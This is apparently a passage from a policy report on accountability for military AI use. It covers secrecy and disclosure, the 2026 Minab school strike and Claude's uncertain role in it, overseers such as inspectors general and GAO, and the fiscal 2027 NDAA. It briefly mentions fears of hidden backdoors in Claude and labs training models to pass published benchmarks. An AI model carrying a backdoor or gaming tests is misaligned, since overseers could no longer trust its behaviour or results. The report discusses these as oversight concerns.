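An adversary could use detailed test results to choose camouflage, write misleading documents or overload a system with the inputs it handles worst. Publishing benchmark questions would let a lab train its model to pass them, and publishing the exact threshold for review might tempt a lab to stay just below it.

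Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined. If the Pentagon published each command's monthly use of AI, a sudden increase in one region could reveal preparations for an operation. Courts take this concern seriously, and officials who see the related information can judge the risk better than a journalist with one document.

Confidentiality can also encourage companies to be candid. The labs told the government about the cryptographic flaws, which stayed secret for months while officials prepared a warning. A lab that expected to see its report in the press the next day might have waited, or told the government less.

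These arguments support withholding particular details for a limited time. They are weaker when the government withholds everything, because secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment. The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but those who decide what to classify may themselves have something to hide.

### What the government and the labs could publish

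Contract terms are the easiest information to start disclosing. The Pentagon could publish each lab's permissions and restrictions and withhold network details, locations and program names. OpenAI published some of the restrictions in its classified agreement within a day of signing, and there is no public sign that this harmed an operation. The Pentagon also publishes its directive on autonomous weapons and its law of war manual, so adversaries can already read about many of the limits on American forces.

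The rules for reviewing models could be public as well. In 2017 the White House published a charter for deciding when agencies should tell a software maker about a flaw and when they may keep it secret for spying. The charter lists the participating agencies and the factors they must consider, but individual decisions stay secret. A similar document for AI could explain who reviews a model, how long they have and how a company can appeal, without revealing the tests.

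Publishing test summaries takes more care. For a model that summarizes intelligence, the Pentagon might publish the number of tasks in the test, a broad range for the rate of serious errors, whether the testers worked for the lab, and whether a poor result ever delayed deployment. It could wait a year before releasing the figures. An enemy would learn little from a range of 1 to 5 percent, but researchers could compare it with the commercial version's results.

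Intelligence agencies already publish some totals about secret work. For 2023, they reported nearly 270,000 foreign targets of one surveillance program without naming them. Since 2015, the law has also let companies use broad bands, such as 0 to 499, to report how many national security orders they receive. The Pentagon could similarly publish counts of serious AI errors and breaches of usage restrictions.

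Such totals can mislead without a measure of how much the models are used. Suppose the Pentagon reported 20 serious errors one year and 40 the next. The models would appear to be getting worse, but if use had grown fivefold, the error rate would have fallen by 60 percent. A low count might also mean that nobody was checking, so the Pentagon would need to describe how it looks for errors.

If their agreements allow it, the labs themselves could disclose whether their safety frameworks cover their government models, which kinds of refusal they have removed, and whether they can see how the customer uses those models. None of these disclosures would show whether a particular surveillance program was legal. Someone with a clearance would have to examine the program itself to determine that.

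## Who can hold the companies and their military customers to account?

Several overseers have the clearances and the duty to examine secret military programs. A missile strike on an Iranian school in 2026 shows that they can find out a lot but have little power to make the Pentagon act on it.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent.

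The school stood beside a military base and had once been part of it. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still listed the building as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the old data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to preliminary findings reported by the Times and quoted by Futurism.

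Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst recorded that the site looked different. The officers planning the attack missed the note, and the military's systems did not share data with one another, The Decoder reported, citing the Los Angeles Times.

AI's role is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. The military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Claude ran inside Maven, but no public evidence shows that it selected or ranked the school, or even processed the faulty record.

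In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans for the strike on an Iranian school (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Bloomberg's September report, which Erfan summarized, cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. This finding is weaker than Erfan's headline suggests, but it probably deserves more weight than the March accounts because the investigators had six more months to work.

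The two explanations are compatible. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster, leaving less opportunity to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 percent of the records in a target database are out of date. If officers prepare 100 targets a day, one is wrong on average, and if their review catches 80 percent of such errors, an average of 0.2 wrong targets a day get through. If software lets the same officers prepare 1,000 targets a day, ten are wrong on average, and if hurried reviewers catch only half of them, five get through. The officers would prepare ten times as many targets and approve 25 times as many wrong ones, even though the software added no errors.

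AI could also have helped. A program that searched every database might have found the analyst's note and warned the officers. The Pentagon's report should address whether Maven could have done this in February and whether anyone asked it to.

Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike on the Minab school, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". He said that this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He was right about the policy, but human approval is only a useful safeguard if the person has the time and information to disagree, and the official record described the school as a military site.

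### A report that stayed secret

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. By March 11, a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault, which a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026).

Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told reporters that the Pentagon then needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. That is a fair reason to extend an inquiry, but the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

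On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation report had been nearly finished for months, but that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold it until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). In early December, there was still no public sign of the report.

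### Commanders, lawyers and suppliers

The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. But an honest mistake is not usually a crime, so an officer who relied on a bad record is more likely to be reprimanded than tried. Lawfare cited two cases. An American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and an American strike in 2021 killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The military disciplined 16 people over the first strike and nobody over the second.

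AI makes it harder to decide which person to blame. At Minab, an officer could blame the intelligence agency for how it coded the target, and the agency could blame whoever missed the note. If Maven ranked the target highly, both could also blame the software.

Military lawyers review many targets in advance, but they only advise the commander and generally work from the same records. A lawyer who sees a building coded as part of a naval base has little reason to object to striking it. They also work for the department they advise. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who were roadblocks to orders. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's lawyers also decide in practice what a lab's model may do.

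The families of the dead would find it very hard to sue Anthropic, which cannot see how the military uses Claude. Palantir has received less attention, but because it supplies Maven, it is better placed to know whether the platform shows an officer how old a record is.

### Inspectors general and auditors

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate any part of the department, subpoena documents from contractors, and report to Congress. The inspector general could also compare what Claude and Maven displayed before the strike with what the officers did, which no outsider can do.

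The Pentagon's inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. The law also lets the secretary of defense stop an investigation that involves sensitive operations or intelligence if he thinks this is necessary to protect national security. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also fire inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

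The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is more independent because it sits outside the executive branch. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million, such as those the labs signed in 2025, must normally let GAO examine the company's records. The Pentagon can waive this requirement if it notifies Congress. GAO would be a good choice to study whether the military keeps its target databases up to date. But its reviews often take a year or more, and it cannot make the Pentagon follow its advice.

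The Defense Contract Audit Agency examines what contractors charge. It might discover that a lab billed for work it never did, but it does not judge whether a model is safe.

### The operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director approves test plans for major programs, reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress, and is independent of the people who buy the equipment.

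This office could have found the kind of weakness that contributed to the Minab strike. Testers could put 50 outdated records into a practice target list, have officers work through it at wartime speed, and count how many the officers catch. This would test the officers and the software together. Testing Claude alone would probably miss the problem, because a model can accurately summarize a false record.

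But the office covers mainly large programs, and the law ties its strongest power to the decision to begin full production. A language model that a lab replaces every few months has no obvious point at which full production begins. The office is also shrinking. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025, to 46 people, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon has argued that the office duplicates other testing and slows down programs. It may duplicate some, but the military services that run the other tests also want the programs to succeed.

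### Congress and the courts

Congress can do more than any other overseer. It can withhold funding, compel testimony and change the law, and its intelligence and armed services committees can see classified information. It has recently used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy, to require the Pentagon to report on its use of AI.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe several reporting requirements. Under the 2024 act, the Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. Under the 2025 act, it must report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act requires officials who waive the directive's review process to send Congress the reasons in an unclassified notice, with any classified details in an annex.

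The 2026 act also requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. A team from across the department must finish the method by June 2027 and assess major systems by January 2028, almost two years after the strike on Minab. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means a system with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a powerful model that only 40 intelligence officers use might not. The act sets no minimum score, so a system could do badly and stay in service.

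Another provision of the 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI, with a report due to Congress by January 31, 2027. The committee has to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth for a briefing on it in March. At the end of June, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline.

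Reporting rules work only if lawmakers follow up. The majority party normally controls hearings and subpoenas, so the lawmakers who asked for the Minab report in July could not easily compel its release. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and could subpoena the report. The Pentagon might still resist, or hand over a classified copy that members cannot discuss in public.

Courts have helped Anthropic much more than they could help the people of Minab. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat, so the families cannot realistically sue the US government under it. The International Criminal Court does not readily have jurisdiction either, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Americans who suspect that the military is using AI to watch them would first have to prove that the surveillance affected them, which the ACLU's plaintiffs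 could not do in their wiretapping case.

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth and outside supporters such as Thayer want elected officials and their appointees to set the limits, without a veto by companies that nobody elected. Their position also has a good practical argument behind it. If four labs each forbid different uses, a commander who uses several of their models in one operation has to know each lab's rules, and may discover mid-operation that one model can't be used for a task. Sole government control also makes it easier to assign blame, because an official could not excuse a failure by pointing to a supplier's terms.

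Control by elected officials is a good principle, but it depends on voters learning what those officials do. If Bloomberg's report is right, Hegseth's office held back the findings on Minab until after the election. Members of Congress could not judge the military's use of AI in that strike either.

Anthropic holds that a supplier may attach conditions to what it sells. A lab knows more than a new customer about how its model fails, and it can write a warning into a contract within weeks, while a law may take years. Its conditions bind only those who choose to buy. OpenAI defends its red lines on similar grounds, and its spokesperson told The Intercept that the red lines are also in its signed agreement.

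Minab is a difficult case for this position. Anthropic had stricter terms than any of its rivals, yet the strike did not violate them, and the company could not find out whether Claude was involved. Terms are most useful before a sale, when they make the customer consider a danger, and much less useful for controlling a war that the supplier cannot see. A company can also drop its terms when it gets new leaders or needs money.

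The third position is that Congress should write the limits, so that neither the Pentagon nor a lab decides alone. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to do this in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. A statute would apply to every supplier, so a lab could not win business by dropping a restriction that its rivals had kept. It would also outlast a change of secretary and legally bind officials to limits set by elected representatives.

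Congress is best placed to set general limits, such as a rule on mass surveillance, which is a question about rights more than engineering. But Congress is slow and often vague, and it may decline to act. A ban written for one kind of model may not suit the next, and the Pentagon would interpret the statute in secret, as it does existing law. Labs should still be free to warn that a model is unready for a task and to refuse to sell it for that purpose, because Congress cannot keep up with each model's faults.

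### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill by 18 votes to 9 on June 10. Its AI provisions came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The text endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but sets conditions.

Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The text retains the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's existing directive and spells out what a system needs to support them:

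- a way for human operators to supervise it, step in or shut it down
- fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. This would be a large new duty for an office that may lose two-thirds of its budget.

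The committee would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, had proposed also banning AI from nuclear targeting. The difference matters because a president could personally order a launch against targets that a model had chosen.

Adam Schiff's Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), is stricter about responsibility. It would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI had contributed. But it defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system. Someone that senior could not check 1,000 targets in a day, so the rule would establish who is responsible for a mistake but might not prevent it.

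Schiff's bill has a more useful provision for a case like Minab. It would require systems to show operators, in real time or close to it, the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs" behind their output. A warning that nobody had checked the record for the school in ten years might have stopped the strike. The bill covers weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritize targets, though the Pentagon could argue that Maven is an information system rather than part of a weapon.

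The committee's text is weaker on surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association, its protections for Americans are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also introduced bills, and the committee used much of Kelly's bill on human judgment. Surveillance was one of the two main questions in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the committee left it largely open.

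The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) found it more favorable to industry than the Senate's. The House bill would speed up changes that make commercial products easier to buy and limit which federal contract clauses apply to them. The Senate committee's bill would require more reports and restrict some officials' travel until they meet set goals. A lab would face fewer rules in a sale under the House bill and more questions afterward under the Senate committee's.

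The House also attached the SAVE Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote and has little to do with defense. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill needed 60 votes. It failed on July 14, with 50 in favor and 46 against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

According to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government waste and abuse, House and Senate negotiators were about to start work on a compromise by mid-September, and the Senate's side might have only the committee text to bring. Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two versions on October 15 in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A month later, Brest (2026) noted in *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* that Republicans had only weeks left to pass their agenda before losing their majority.

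As of December 5, there was no public sign of a final text or vote. The long-run average is for these acts to become law about 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November, but several recent ones passed in late December. If Congress does not finish before the new members take office in January, the bill will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

### Which failures would reform have prevented?

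People who want tighter control of military AI mostly propose some combination of statutory limits, published contract terms, independent testing and narrower powers to blacklist suppliers. The Senate committee's records and repository are another option, and each of these measures would have helped with a different failure.

| Reform | Minab strike | Blacklisting of Anthropic | Hidden or disputed contract terms |
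|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory use limits | Unlikely | Probably | In part |
| Published terms | No | No | Yes |
| Independent testing | Possibly | In part | No |
| Narrower designation powers | No | In part | No |
| Target records and incident repository | Only if near misses had come first | No | No |

**Statutory use limits** would have removed much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the law had already banned mass surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, and lethal attacks without human approval, an "any lawful use" clause would have excluded both. Anthropic could then have signed it without giving up its two main restrictions. The same law would not have prevented the strike on the school, because a person approved it and believed the target was military. To prevent that error, a statute would have to regulate how officers verify targets, for example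 by requiring a recent image of any building they plan to hit.

Publishing the contract terms would have shown whether OpenAI agreed to "minimal refusal rates" and whether Google's limits bind the Pentagon. It would not have prevented the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, whose two restrictions were already public. It also would not have revealed what happened at Minab, because Anthropic's policy allowed the use.

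**Independent testing** is the reform most likely to have prevented the strike, but only if the testers had examined the whole process from the database to the officer's approval. Checking Claude for the hidden backdoors that the Pentagon feared might also have weakened the case for blacklisting Anthropic. Congress could arrange such testing without a new agency by rejecting the cut to the test office, giving it staff who understand language models, and letting it test software that never reaches a formal production decision.

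**Narrower designation powers** would protect suppliers more than civilians. Congress could limit the supply chain laws to companies that act covertly or answer to a foreign government, and require the Pentagon to give notice before a designation unless it persuades a judge that the matter is urgent. These limits would probably have prevented the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, but they would not have stopped Hegseth's order to contractors, which had no basis in any statute. The Pentagon might also need longer to exclude a supplier that really was planning sabotage.

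**Target records and an incident repository** would mainly help after a failure. In March, the Minab investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, and they should have been able to trace it with a complete log. A repository could prevent a strike only if officers had already caught and reported similar errors, and someone had corrected the database as a result. Officers are more likely to report near misses if they do not expect to be punished for them, but protecting them from punishment may be hard to combine with naming a commander to blame.

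None of these proposals would have made the Pentagon publish its findings. Whenever an American strike kills a large number of civilians, Congress could require an unclassified summary within a fixed time, perhaps six months, including whether AI helped select the target. The 2026 act's rule on autonomous weapons waivers already works this way, with a notice that can be made public and a classified annex. For the Minab strike, a six-month deadline would have fallen at the end of August, more than two months before the election.
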